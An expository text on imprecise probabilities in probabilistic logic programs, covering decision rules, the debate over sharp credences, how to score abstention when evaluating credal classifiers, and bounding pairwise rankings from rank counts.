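Programs can also represent actions. In *Solving Decision Theory Problems with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, Azzolini, Bellodi and colleagues (2024) add decisions and rewards to answer set programs with open rules. In one example, a shop can send advertisements to Anna and Bob, at a cost of 2 each. Anna goes shopping with probability .8 and Bob with probability .5. If Anna receives an advertisement and goes shopping, she buys either spaghetti, worth 6 to the shop, or steak, worth 1. Bob buys spaghetti or beans, both worth 7. The shop can sell only one portion of spaghetti.

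| Advertise to | Lowest expected reward | Highest expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Anna | −1.2 | 2.8 |
| Bob | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| both | .3 | 4.3 |

The system returns two strategies, one with the best lower reward (Bob) and one with the best upper reward (both). Someone following the worst-case rule would choose the first, and someone hoping for the best would choose the second. The two strategies differ more sharply in another example from the paper, where one has an expected reward of exactly .6 and the other has a range from −2.76 to 1.16.

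The choice between the two strategies depends on how often Anna buys spaghetti after an advertisement. If she does so on a share γ of her trips, advertising to her adds 4γ − 1.2 to the expected reward. It is therefore worthwhile if γ is above 30%, and the shop may well know whether it is.

Azzolini and colleagues assume that Anna's and Bob's trips are independent, but the assumption doesn't affect the expected total in this example, because that total is the sum of the expected rewards from each person. Bob's purchase is worth 7 regardless of what Anna buys. If a reward depended on both of them shopping on the same day, not knowing how their trips were related would widen the ranges further.

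### Picking one number from the interval

Someone who has to report a single probability could take the midpoint of the interval, which is .35 for Andrea with everything open. But midpoints don't always satisfy the rules of probability. One example is the midpoints for how many of rain, car and late work occur on a given day.

| How many occur | Interval | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| none | [.20, .50] | .35 |
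| exactly one | [.20, .80] | .50 |
| exactly two | [0, .30] | .15 |
| all three | [0, .10] | .05 |

Exactly one of the four rows must be true, but their midpoints add up to 1.05. A person who pays the midpoint price for a ticket on each row, worth 1 if that row is true, is certain to lose .05.

The philosopher Adam Elga raises a different objection in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). He asks why evidence too thin to justify an exact probability would justify an exact betting price. He also claimed in that paper that people who use the midpoints of their probability intervals bet as if they had ordinary probabilities. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he withdraws that claim and credits Sarah Moss with a counterexample.

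The worst-case rule uses a different probability for each answer, the one least favorable to it. For the interval [.20, .50], it evaluates "yes" as if `h` had probability .20 and "no" as if it had .50. If abstaining is impossible and both errors are equally bad, the rule always gives the same answer as the midpoint, because "yes" guarantees more than "no" exactly when the lower and upper probabilities add up to more than 1, which is also when the midpoint is above .5. The two rules can disagree once abstention is allowed. If abstaining is worth v = .55, a midpoint of .35 leads to "no", which has an expected value of .65, but the worst-case rule abstains because "no" guarantees only .50.

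A third method is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(world) log P(world). Entropy is highest when probability is spread as evenly as possible, so supporters of this method argue that it adds the least information to what the program states. But if a program specifies only marginals and its alternatives share no atoms, this distribution is the independent one, so a user who switches to maximum entropy because they doubt the independence assumption gets the same answers as before. This is because the entropy of a joint distribution is at most the sum of the entropies of its parts, which the marginals fix, and equals that sum only if the parts are independent.

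Maximum entropy differs from multiplying the marginals when facts constrain each other. In the hotel database, where the suite has probability .25 and excludes both standard rooms, maximum entropy gives the two standard rooms a joint probability of .33, while multiplying their marginals gives .25.

These methods can also lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a machine has seven parts, each failing with probability .10, and the query is whether at least one fails. The interval is [.10, .70]. The midpoint, .40, gives the answer "no", while the maximum-entropy probability, .52, gives "yes". The marginals don't support one answer over the other.

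### The dispute over sharp probabilities

Philosophers disagree about whether a person with too little information should have a single probability. Levi distinguishes people who are committed to one probability but can't say exactly what it is, for lack of time or self-knowledge, from people who know their own mind but decline to pick one because the evidence doesn't rule out the alternatives. Levi considers declining to pick one rational, and Walley thinks it is the right response to sparse evidence. The credal set of a logic program fits this view closely, since it contains exactly the distributions that the stated probabilities don't rule out.

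One reason to accept this view is that being undecided differs from being indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test in which one of two goods becomes slightly better. Someone who was indifferent between them will now prefer the improved one, but someone who was undecided may not. For example, suppose one ticket pays if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays if exactly one of the two switches is on. Adding a cent to the coin ticket's prize doesn't show that it is now the better ticket, though a person who assigned probability .5 to both events would have to prefer it.

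Another reason comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "not red" than on "not blue". No single distribution explains both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. A credal set with a suitable decision rule can explain them. Critics suggest that people may simply suspect whoever offers the bet of tampering with the urn.

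Elga uses two bets on a proposition H to argue that rational people must have single probabilities. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. A person hears about both bets in advance, is offered them one after the other, and learns nothing about H in between. Taking both earns $5 for certain, so it can't be rational to refuse both. Someone with a single probability for H never refuses both, because bet A is attractive if that probability is below .60 and bet B is attractive if it is above .40. Suppose instead that the person has the interval [.10, .80] for H. At worst, bet A has an expected loss of $5 and bet B an expected loss of $7.50, so someone who judges each bet separately by its worst case refuses both. Maximality and E-admissibility at least allow refusing both.

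On this scale, refusing one of these bets is worth v = .40. With equal stakes, answering the same query once with "yes" and once with "no" earns exactly 1, while abstaining twice earns 2v, so the argument against abstaining works only when v is below .5. At v = .55, abstaining twice is better, and someone who gives H probability .5 would also abstain both times. The problem returns when the stakes are unequal. For Andrea's interval of [.20, .50], a cautious buyer refuses to pay .30 for a ticket on `h` and also refuses to pay .60 for a ticket on "not `h`". Together the tickets cost .90 and pay 1, so the buyer gives up a certain gain of .10.

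One remedy is to judge the two choices together, for example by planning ahead or by ruling out some sequences of choices. Elga replies that a person who has already refused bet A faces the same possible gains and losses from bet B as someone who was never offered A. If both care only about money, it is hard to see why only one of them should be allowed to refuse bet B.

Elga concedes in the errata, however, that the argument fails against one rule. A person who follows the worst-case rule and foresees their own later choices will accept bet A, because they know they will then accept bet B and be certain of $5. If they refused A, they would later refuse B too and earn nothing. But following this rule sometimes means paying to avoid information, as in the example of the ticket on the first coin.

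Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions without those assumptions. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, avoids Elga's argument by treating imprecise beliefs as a kind of vagueness.

There is no agreed decision rule for imprecise probabilities. Bradley (2018), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, raises a problem for three candidates and concludes that the search isn't over. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, shows that many alternatives to expected utility don't recommend themselves when used to choose a decision theory. A participant in the online discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* objects on practical grounds that, when uncertainty is wide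 enough, maximality permits almost everything and the worst-case rule makes every option look terrible.

This dispute matters less to users of logic programs than it might seem, because the marginals imply the same interval whatever an ideally rational person should believe. Elga's argument also doesn't support the independence answer in particular, since Elga says that the same evidence may permit several probabilities, as long as each person has just one. At v = .55, a person who settles on .36 for `h` would say "no", and another who settles on .48 would abstain.

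When several decisions depend on the same facts, software could easily make the mistake of taking the worst case separately for each, which may combine distributions that can't all be true. It should instead find the lowest total reward for the whole group of decisions, which takes a single linear program if there is one choice space. For the two tickets, this gives a guaranteed profit of .10.

### When to answer and when to abstain

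The loss from an error largely determines v. If a right answer gains g, a wrong one loses l, and abstaining changes nothing, then v = l / (g + l). Elga's bets have g = 15 and l = 10, so v is .40. If a wrong answer loses nine times what a right one gains, v is .90, and even the independence answer of .36 for Andrea is too uncertain to act on.

Abstaining is also more attractive if someone else can take over. Suppose a reviewer is right 75% of the time and each review costs a tenth of what a right answer is worth. Then v is .65, and the friends should abstain in all three rows of Andrea's table. The 75% has to be the reviewer's accuracy on the undecided queries, and a reviewer who has only the same marginals as the program has no extra information for deciding them.

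A further test or a search through old records can help in the same way. In Andrea's case, evidence that late work is independent of rain and the car would raise the guaranteed reward from .55, for abstaining, to .60, for "no". That evidence is therefore worth up to .05 to someone who follows the worst-case rule. Sometimes it is better to use less evidence, because conditioning on a fact whose relation to the query is unknown can make a decided query undecided.

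Delay lowers v, and sometimes there is no way to abstain. If the friends must book a table within the hour and can't reach Andrea, not deciding means not booking for her, which is the same as answering "no". They then need a rule for choosing between the two answers, such as the worst-case rule or maximum entropy. Reporting the interval alongside the answer still shows how much the answer depends on that rule.

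It also matters whether the decision will come up again. For a single decision, the interval may be the only information available. If the friends face the same question every working day, they can record whether Andrea comes. As with the matched records earlier, 100 days may be enough to settle the answer without any assumption about dependence. Abstaining during those days loses little if v is close to the value of a right answer, and the friends can collect the same records whether or not they guess.

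## Measuring the trade-off between coverage and accuracy

If Andrea's friends keep a record of what she actually did, they can check whether abstaining helped. The obvious figure to report is how often the system's answers were right, but a system can raise that figure simply by abstaining on everything difficult. A useful comparison needs three numbers:

- Coverage is the share of queries that receive a decision.
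- Accuracy on decided queries is the share of those decisions that turn out to be right.
- Accuracy on undecided queries is how often a method that always answers is right on the queries that the cautious method leaves undecided.

For a logic program, the always-answering method can return "yes" if the independence answer is above .5 and "no" otherwise. The third number also requires outcomes for the undecided queries, so the friends should keep recording outcomes after the system abstains.

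### When abstaining raises the average score

Suppose again that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention v. Let C be the coverage, D the accuracy on decided queries and U the accuracy on undecided ones. If both methods give the same answer to every decided query, their average scores are

always answering: C × D + (1 − C) × U

abstaining when undecided: C × D + (1 − C) × v

and abstaining changes the average score by

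(1 − C) × (v − U).

So abstaining pays exactly when v is greater than U. The accuracy on decided queries cancels out.

For example, suppose a system decides 800 of 1,000 queries and gets 90% of them right, while the independence answer is right on 70% of the other 200. The undecided queries are harder, so abstaining on them raises the accuracy of the answers given from 86% to 90%. But if each abstention scores v = .50, the average score over all 1,000 queries falls from .86 to .82. Abstaining raises the average score only if v is above .70.

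The two methods can disagree on decided queries only if some of the program's alternatives share atoms. The change then also includes C times the difference between the two methods' accuracy on decided queries.

### What an abstention between two answers should score

The costs of a particular decision usually determine v, but researchers who compare methods on public data sets have no such costs to use. They have mostly studied classifiers, which assign an item to one of several classes. A credal classifier uses a set of distributions and returns each class unless another class beats it under every distribution in the set. If there are only two classes, returning both is an abstention.

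*Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) uses a betting game to derive a score for answers that may contain several classes. Each bet must be on a single class, and a correct bet pays 1. A classifier that returns k classes must therefore pick one of them, perhaps at random. If it picks each with probability 1/k and the right class is among them, it wins with probability 1/k, whatever the true proportions of the classes. Any other way of picking gives some class a probability below 1/k, and that class could always be the right one. So 1/k is the highest expected payoff the classifier can guarantee when the right class is among the k. This score is called discounted accuracy, and it is 0.5 for two classes.

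Discounted accuracy gives the same average score, .5, to a doctor who admits to not knowing which of two diseases a patient has and to one who guesses at random. The first doctor always scores .5, while the second sometimes scores 0 and sometimes 1, so a risk-averse person prefers the first. Zaffalon and colleagues express this preference with a concave utility function, whose curve flattens as the score rises, so that a certain .5 is worth more than an even chance of 0 or 1. They consider values from .6 to .8 reasonable for an abstention between two classes, and use .65 in their experiments.

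Two curves have become common. If x is the discounted accuracy of an answer, they are

u65(x) = 1.6x − .6x²

u80(x) = 2.2x − 1.2x²

Each is named after its value at x = .5.

| Classes returned, including the right one | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | .50 | .65 | .80 |
| 3 | .33 | .47 | .60 |
| 10 | .10 | .15 | .21 |

An answer that leaves out the right class scores 0 on all three.

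The argument from risk aversion weakens when the same person relies on many answers. Zaffalon and colleagues contrast a patient, who cares about one diagnosis, with an online trader, who cares about the day's total, where good and bad guesses tend to even out. With a logarithmic utility for the total score, the advantage of always abstaining over guessing between two classes falls from about .056 for one answer to .005 for a hundred. For a system that handles thousands of queries for one user, a value of .65 or .80 therefore needs another justification, such as a reviewer who can take over.

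Another way to set the value of an abstention is to show a user the answers of two classifiers and ask which is better, as Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) do in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* In one of their examples, the first classifier always gives a single answer and is right 80% of the time. The second gives a single right answer 65% of the time and returns two classes, one of them right, 20% of the time. If there are only two classes, returning both is an abstention. If the classifiers otherwise agree, the first is right in 15 of every 20 cases where the second abstains, so a user who prefers the second must value an abstention at more than .75. Each further comparison roughly halves the range of possible values. In simulations on six data sets, a comparison took between 4 and 12 examples, but the procedure has not yet been tried on real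 users.

### Three small data sets

The first evidence comes from naive Bayes, a classifier that treats an item's features as independent once its class is known. The naive credal classifier makes the same assumption but starts from a set of prior distributions instead of one. It returns a single class only if that class is the most probable under every prior in the set. Naive Bayes then returns the same class, so the break-even formula applies.

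*Likelihood-Based Naive Credal Classifier* (Antonucci, Cattaneo and Corani, 2011) compared two kinds of credal classifier on public two-class data sets. The table shows the paper's results for the naive credal classifier on three of these, along with the change in average score from abstaining.

| Data set | Coverage | Accuracy, decided | Accuracy, undecided | Change at v = .50 | Change at v = .65 |
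|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 96.1% | 75.6% | 58.6% | −.3 points | +.2 points |
| Haberman | 95.1% | 73.3% | 45.6% | +.2 points | +1.0 points |
| Hepatitis | 95.3% | 85.7% | 60.3% | −.5 points | +.2 points |

(The published table swaps two columns for Hepatitis, giving 84.0% as the accuracy on undecided cases and 60.3% as the discounted accuracy. But discounted accuracy must be .953 × 85.7% + .047 × 50% = 84.0%, so the two figures belong the other way round.)

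Naive Bayes did much worse on the undecided cases in all three data sets, but abstaining helps only for Haberman at v = .50, and for all three at v = .65. The changes are small because the credal classifier abstained on fewer than 5% of cases.

The accuracies on undecided cases are also uncertain. Haberman has 306 cases, so about 15 were undecided, and the standard error of an accuracy measured on 15 cases is about 13 percentage points. The measured 45.6% could easily have been above 50%. Distinguishing an accuracy of 60% from a v of .65 by two standard errors takes about 380 undecided cases, or about 9,600 cases in all at a coverage of 96%.

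Zaffalon and colleagues varied the amount of training data on a set of chess endgames. With 5 training examples, the credal classifier decided only 2% of cases, and with 150 it decided 85%. The accuracy of naive Bayes on the undecided cases stayed between 59% and 65% throughout. At v = .65, abstaining therefore never lost, and gained about 6 points with 5 examples but only 1 point with 150. At v = .60, it was slightly worse overall, and at v = .50 it always lost. (Their paper states the break-even test with the inequality reversed, but reads the results correctly.)

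### A larger study with missing data

Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, used 18 public data sets. They deleted 5% of all feature values at random, then trained on half of each data set and tested on the other half. They repeated the deletion 100 times and averaged the results.

The naive credal classifier decided 91.1% of cases. Naive Bayes was right on 83.2% of these and 48.4% of the rest, and it was less accurate on the undecided cases in every data set. The 48.4% is not comparable with a v of .50, because ten of the data sets have more than two classes. On one of these, a letter-recognition task with 26 classes, naive Bayes got 22.0% of the undecided cases right. The credal classifier returned 2.7 letters on average in these cases, and the right letter was among them 57.7% of the time. If every answer had the average size,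 the credal classifier's discounted accuracy would be about .21, slightly worse than naive Bayes, and its u65 score would be about .29, clearly better.

The break-even test is simplest for the eight data sets with two classes. The table gives results for two versions of the credal classifier. The first assumes that values are missing at random, which was true in these tests. The second makes no assumption about why values are missing, so it returns a single class only if that class wins for every possible way of filling them in.

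| Data set | Coverage, first version | Accuracy, undecided | Change at v = .65 | Coverage, second version | Accuracy, undecided | Change at v = .65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 91.8% | 47% | +1.5 | 66.7% | 54.1% | +3.6 |
| Chess endgames | 98.4% | 48% | +.3 | 5.4% | 86.1% | −20.0 |
| Monks 1 | 87.4% | 51.2% | +1.7 | 39.7% | 61.6% | +2.1 |
| Monks 2 | 86.6% | 54.6% | +1.4 | 15.3% | 58.9% | +5.2 |
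| Monks 3 | 99.2% | 64% | 0 | 67.3% | 91.7% | −8.7 |
| Sonar | 90.9% | 59% | +.5 | 41.8% | 74.6% | −5.6 |
| Spambase | 99.5% | 31% | +.2 | 42.1% | 83.3% | −10.6 |
| Spect | 90.8% | 44% | +1.9 | 53.9% | 59.8% | +2.4 |

At v = .50, abstaining raises the score in four of the eight data sets with the first version and in none with the second. At v = .65, abstaining never lowers the score with the first version, but it does in four data sets with the second. On the chess endgames, the second version was right every time it gave an answer, while naive Bayes was right on 86.1% of the cases the second version left undecided. Abstaining on those cases lowers the score by 20 points because naive Bayes, though less accurate there, was still far above 65%.

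Corani and Zaffalon acknowledge that the second version can be too cautious when values go missing in a simple way. They tried a less benign process, which deleted different values from the training and test halves. Naive Bayes then did worse on the undecided cases, but at v = .65 the second version was still worthwhile in the same four data sets.

Neither version directly tests intervals from logic programs, since both assume that features are independent given the class. But the second is the closer parallel because it allows every way of filling the gaps, however unlikely, much as a choice space allows every dependence compatible with the marginals. If dependences in real programs are usually mild, wide intervals could cause the same kind of unnecessary abstention.

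### Comparing methods at equal coverage

So far the system with a single probability has had to answer every query, but in practice it can abstain too, by following Chow's rule. A high v therefore does not in itself favour intervals. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same family of scores to get set-valued answers from one distribution. The best answer always consists of the most probable classes, so it is enough to sort the classes and decide how many to return. With probabilities of .5, .4 and .1 and the u65 score, returning one class has an expected score of .50, returning two has .585 and returning three has .47, so returning two is best. When there are only two classes, this method is Chow's rule with v = .65.

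A fair test therefore lets both methods abstain and compares them at the same coverage. Each method ranks the queries by how trustworthy its answers are and answers the same number from the top. A method that gives a single probability can rank queries by its distance from .5, and one that gives an interval can rank them by the larger of the rewards that "yes" and "no" guarantee. Since both methods abstain equally often, v cancels out, and the method that is right more often on the queries it answers has the higher score. Repeating this for every coverage gives a curve, called a risk-coverage curve if it plots the error rate against coverage and an accuracy-rejection curve if it plots accuracy against the share of abstentions.

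Suppose a system has 200 queries but may answer only 100. Half concern biased coins known to land heads with probability .65. The other half ask whether at least one of a machine's ten parts fails, where each part fails with probability .10. If the parts fail independently, the probability that at least one fails is .651. Without that assumption, it can be anywhere in the interval [.10, 1].

- Ranking by the independence answer puts the machines just ahead of the coins. If the parts fail independently, about 65 of the 100 answers are right. If they tend to fail together, so that only 30% of the machines have a failure, about 30 are right.
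- Ranking by the interval puts the coins first, and about 65 answers are right in either case.

If each part instead fails with probability .20, the independence answer rises to .893, but the interval is still wide, at [.20, 1]. The interval method answers the coins as before and gets 65 right, while the other method gets 89 right if the parts are independent. Intervals therefore do better at equal coverage only if the real dependences are strong enough to make the independence answer unreliable, which cannot be determined from the intervals.

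Corani and Zaffalon looked at whether a threshold on naive Bayes could replace the credal classifier. They note that it could if all intervals had the same width, since a higher threshold would then pick out the same cases, but in practice the widths differ. In the Spambase data, the credal classifier decided about 40% of the cases that naive Bayes gave a probability between 50% and 55%. In the smaller Spect data set, with 67 training examples, it decided none of the cases that naive Bayes gave a probability below 75%, and naive Bayes was no better than chance on them.

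The difference also appears where naive Bayes is most confident. Across all 18 data sets, it gave its answer a probability above 90% in 62% of cases. The credal classifier left 1.5% of these confident cases undecided. Naive Bayes was right on 54% of the undecided cases and 94% of the rest. With a 90% threshold, naive Bayes would have answered all of them. But the undecided cases are so few that removing them raises accuracy in the confident group by only about half a percentage point. These figures compare cases with similar probabilities and do not compare the methods at equal coverage.

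### Recent comparisons

Most current work draws these curves for neural networks. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair test, because it summarises the same predictions in two ways. It takes several predictions from one network or group of networks and represents them both as a credal set and as an evenly weighted collection of distributions. Neither summary was better overall across 14 benchmarks, 6 kinds of model and 10 runs of each. Which one did better depended on the formula used to turn each summary into a measure of uncertainty, and the two differed less in deciding when to abstain than in detecting unfamiliar kinds of input.

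For two classes, one measure of uncertainty for credal sets is the width of the interval. Width would be a poor guide to when to abstain on a logic program's queries. The interval [.49, .51] is very narrow, but an answer based on it is right only about half the time. The interval [.60, 1] is wide but still supports "yes", because every probability in it is above .5.

With a bad measure of uncertainty, abstaining can even lower accuracy. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares credal methods on two classes of microscope images of tissue, and one method became less accurate as it abstained more. The paper's new method had the best curve of accuracy against abstention. The paper also reports the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain, so that a method doesn't look better at abstaining just because its network was more accurate to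 begin with. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% counts as 0.5.

Many studies reduce the curve to the area under it. *probly* (2026), a software library, does this for 23 methods on two standard image collections. But the area averages over all levels of coverage, including ones a particular user would never choose. Someone who needs to answer 95% of queries should compare the curves at 95% coverage.

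Accuracy can also be the wrong measure to plot. If only 2% of patients have a disease, answering "no" every time is 98% accurate. *Estimation of Confidence Bounds in Binary Classification* (2026) describes a method that returns only a lower and an upper bound for each case, and it plots precision and recall, rather than accuracy, against coverage. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of true "yes" cases that the method finds.

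Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, score the credal set without first turning it into an answer. The score is the distance from the truth to the nearest point of the set plus λ times a measure of the set's imprecision, and lower is better. The user chooses λ, which plays much the same role as v. For a yes-or-no query, the interval [0, 1] has distance 0 and imprecision log 2, or .69, while an exact probability of .5 has distance .69 and imprecision 0. The two tie at λ = 1, just as an abstention ties with a random guess at v = .5. The interval scores better when λ is below 1.

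In this literature, "coverage" can also mean the share of cases in which the true distribution lies in the credal set, as it does in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026). A system that returned [0, 1] for every query would have 100% coverage in that sense and 0% in the sense used here.

Another line of work measures how far a model can change before its answer does. *Robustness quantification* (2025) defines the robustness of a prediction as the smallest perturbation of the model's distribution that puts it in doubt, and *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) treats this as a complement to the usual measures of uncertainty. The idea carries over to logic programs. Mix the independent distribution with a share ε of the least favourable distribution in the credal set, and find the ε at which the query's probability reaches .5. For an independence answer q below .5 and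 an upper probability u, this is

ε = (.5 − q) / (u − q).

For an answer above .5, the lower probability takes the place of u, and both differences change sign.

| Query | Independence answer | Interval | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one of seven parts fails, each .10 | .52 | [.10, .70] | .05 |
| all ten facts true, each .90 | .35 | [0, .90] | .27 |
| Andrea meets her friends, all three open | .36 | [.20, .50] | 1 |
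| Andrea meets her friends, rain and car open | .36 | [.32, .40] | above 1 |

Queries with ε above 1 are decided, and the rest are undecided. Among the undecided queries, a small departure from independence is enough to overturn the first answer, while the probability for Andrea's friends would reach one half only under the most extreme dependence possible. Ranking queries by ε lets a system abstain on the most fragile answers first, at whatever coverage the user needs.

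## Ranking objects from rank counts

Antonucci and Facchini tried out credal choice logic on one task, ranking objects from incomplete records. Suppose three horses, A, B and C, have raced each other many times, but the record shows only how often each finished first, second and third. We want to know whether A usually finishes ahead of B. In the terms of *Multiresolution Analysis of Incomplete Rankings* (2014), the record holds "absolute" information, about one horse's place among all three, while the query concerns "relative" information, about the order of two.

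### One place per horse and one horse per place

The program has an atom for each horse in each place, so `a1` means that A finishes first.

```
one choice space:
  { a1: .7,  a2: .2,  a3: .1 }      { a1, b1, c1 }
  { b1: .2,  b2: .5,  b3: .3 }      { a2, b2, c2 }
  { c1: .1,  c2: .3,  c3: .6 }      { a3, b3, c3 }

q :- a1, b2.
q :- a1, b3.
q :- a2, b3.
```

The alternatives on the left give each horse exactly one place, and those on the right give each place to exactly one horse. Every atom belongs to two alternatives, so all six must share a choice space. A coherent total choice is a ranking, and there are six of them. The atom `q` is true when A finishes ahead of B. (Antonucci and Facchini print the condition on the two positions the wrong way round, which would make `q` true when A finishes behind B.)

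Overlapping alternatives can leave a program with no distribution, as with the three night guards, but that can't happen here. In a table with a row for each horse and a column for each place, every row and column adds up to 1, and by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem any such table is a mixture of rankings. *Ranking via Sinkhorn Propagation* gives n² − 2n + 2 as the most rankings needed for n objects, which is five for three horses and 37 for seven.

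One way to find a mixture is to pick a ranking whose atoms all have positive probability, give it a weight equal to the smallest of those probabilities, subtract that weight from each of its atoms in the table, and repeat. The least probable atom in ABC is `b2`, so ABC gets .5. ACB, BAC, BCA and CAB then get .2, .1, .1 and .1, which leaves nothing in the table. A suitable ranking always exists while any probability remains. If each row still adds up to r, any k horses have a total probability of kr, and each place can hold only r, so those horses have positive probability in at least k places. By Hall's marriage theorem, every horse can therefore get a different place in which it has positive probability.

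The theorem applies only when the sums are exactly 1. If 1/3 is rounded to .33 in the input to a solver, the rows add up to .99 and no distribution fits exactly. Smoothing can cause the same problem. With N races and n horses, adding 1 to each count and dividing by N + 2, as for a yes-or-no fact, makes the sums greater than 1 when there are more than two horses. Adding 2/n to each count instead keeps the sums at 1.

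### Three horses worked out

The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB together put each horse once in each place, and so do ACB, BAC and CBA. We can therefore take probability t from each ranking in the first group and add t to each in the second without changing any marginal. With three horses, no other kind of change preserves the marginals. A is ahead of B in two rankings of the first group and one of the second, so the probability of `q` falls by t.

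The table shows the extreme distributions for two sets of marginals. In one, every marginal is 1/3. The other is the program above.

| Ranking | A ahead of B? | Equal marginals: highest | Equal marginals: lowest | Program above: highest | Program above: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | yes | 1/3 | 0 | .5 | .4 |
| BCA | no | 1/3 | 0 | .1 | 0 |
| CAB | yes | 1/3 | 0 | .1 | 0 |
| ACB | yes | 0 | 1/3 | .2 | .3 |
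| BAC | no | 0 | 1/3 | .1 | .2 |
| CBA | no | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | .1 |
| **A ahead of B** | | **2/3** | **1/3** | **.80** | **.70** |

With equal marginals the interval is [1/3, 2/3], so the query is undecided. Both extremes are cycles. In the first, A beats B in two thirds of the races, B beats C in two thirds, and C beats A in two thirds. The second reverses all three majorities. Both cycles are consistent with the same record.

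For the program above, the interval for A ahead of B is [.70, .80]. The intervals are [.80, .90] for A ahead of C and [.60, .70] for B ahead of C. All three lie above .5, so the rank counts are enough to rank A first, B second and C third. If the races had the shares .5, .2, .1, .1 and .1 found earlier, A beat B in 80% of them, which is the upper end of the interval for that pair.

For three horses, the bounds have a closed form:

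max(P(A first), P(B last), 1 − P(B first) − P(A last)) ≤ P(A ahead of B)

P(A ahead of B) ≤ min(1 − P(B first), 1 − P(A last), P(A first) + P(B last))

Each term comes from an inequality that holds in every ranking. For example, A is ahead of B whenever A finishes first, so A's .70 for first place is a lower bound on the probability that A beats B. B beats A in the 20% of races that B wins, so .80 is an upper bound.

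The marginals may fail to fix the distribution with only three objects, as an illustration in Antonucci and Facchini shows, although they remark only that this may happen "even with four objects only". The illustration has 18 rankings of a, b and c: three of abc, five of acb, two of bac, four of bca, three of cab and one of cba. Here a is ahead of b in 11 of the 18, or 61%, but the rank counts alone give only the interval [.44, .67]. The intervals for the other two pairs are [.50, .72] and [.33, .56], so the counts don't decide the order of any pair.

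### More than three objects

With more objects, the same rank counts usually allow a wider range of joint distributions. If each of n objects is equally likely to take every place, the chance that one is ahead of another can be anywhere from 1/n to 1 − 1/n. To reach the upper end, we can start with a ranking that has A directly above B and repeatedly move the last object to the front. This gives n rankings, which we treat as equally likely, and A is ahead of B in all but the one where B comes first.

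The data sets in the 2018 experiment had four to seven objects.

| Data set | Objects | Possible rankings | Pairs | Interval with equal marginals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 4 | 24 | 6 | [.25, .75] |
| Stock | 5 | 120 | 10 | [.20, .80] |
| Glass | 6 | 720 | 15 | [.17, .83] |
| Bodyfat | 7 | 5,040 | 21 | [.14, .86] |

All of these are small enough for a linear program with one unknown per ranking. Twenty objects have over two quintillion rankings, but a smaller linear program still gives exact bounds. For each pair of places that A and B might take, it has one unknown for the probability of that pair and one for the joint probability of that pair and each possible place of each other object. These unknowns are enough because, by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any values with the right row and column sums for a fixed pair of places come from a mixture of rankings. Twenty objects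 require about 123,500 unknowns, which current software can handle. Comparing two objects is therefore much easier than probabilistic satisfiability in general.

### What "independent" means for a ranking

An independence answer is harder to define here than in the earlier examples, because independent draws can put two horses in the same place. Multiplying the marginals of A and B in the program above gives .62 for A ahead, .11 for B ahead and .27 for a tie. We could exclude the tie, or every outcome that isn't a ranking, and rescale. To find a starting value for bisection, Antonucci and Facchini also adjust the inputs to keep the marginals right, as in the hotel example.

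The table compares these versions. In its last row, 51% of races end CAB and 49% end BCA, and no other distribution has the same marginals.

| Example | Exact interval | Plain product | No tie between A and B | Only real rankings | Adjusted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal marginals | [.33, .67] | .33 | .50 | .50 | .50 |
| program above | [.70, .80] | .62 | .85 | .89 | .76 |
| the 18 rankings | [.44, .67] | .42 | .63 | .64 | .58 |
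| 51% CAB, 49% BCA | .51 | .26 | .35 | .53 | .51 |

Only the last version always lies in the interval. The plain product also causes a problem when the threshold is .5. For the 18 rankings, it gives .42 for a ahead of b and .25 for b ahead of a, so a system using that threshold would answer "no" to both.

In the last row, the first two versions favour B although A finishes ahead of B in 51% of the races. Neither uses the fact that A finishes second exactly when B finishes last. The interval method gets this right because it also uses the places open to C.

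Awarding points for each place, as many sports do, also avoids the need for the joint distribution. *Ranking via Sinkhorn Propagation* (2011) points out that the marginals determine the expected value of any score that is a sum over objects and their places. But the resulting order depends on how many points each place earns. *Positional Voting and Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (2019) shows that different choices of points can produce up to four of the six possible orders from a single set of votes on three candidates. Points also measure something other than the query probability. In the last row of the table, B has the better average place, 2.02 against 2.49 for A, yet A finishes ahead of B more often.

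### The experiment of 2018

Antonucci and Facchini had complete rankings for all four data sets, but gave their program only the smoothed marginals. They computed an interval for each pair with a PSAT solver and bisection, and abstained if the interval contained .5. They also produced an answer for every pair by treating the marginals as independent, and scored these answers separately on the pairs where the interval method decided and those where it abstained. They took the correct answer for each pair from the complete rankings.

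In all four data sets, the independence answer was less accurate on the undecided pairs. Antonucci and Facchini conclude that their method abstains where a less cautious one would make more mistakes. They show the accuracies only as bars in a chart, without figures, and don't report the coverage or the number of queries. They also don't specify which version of independence they scored.

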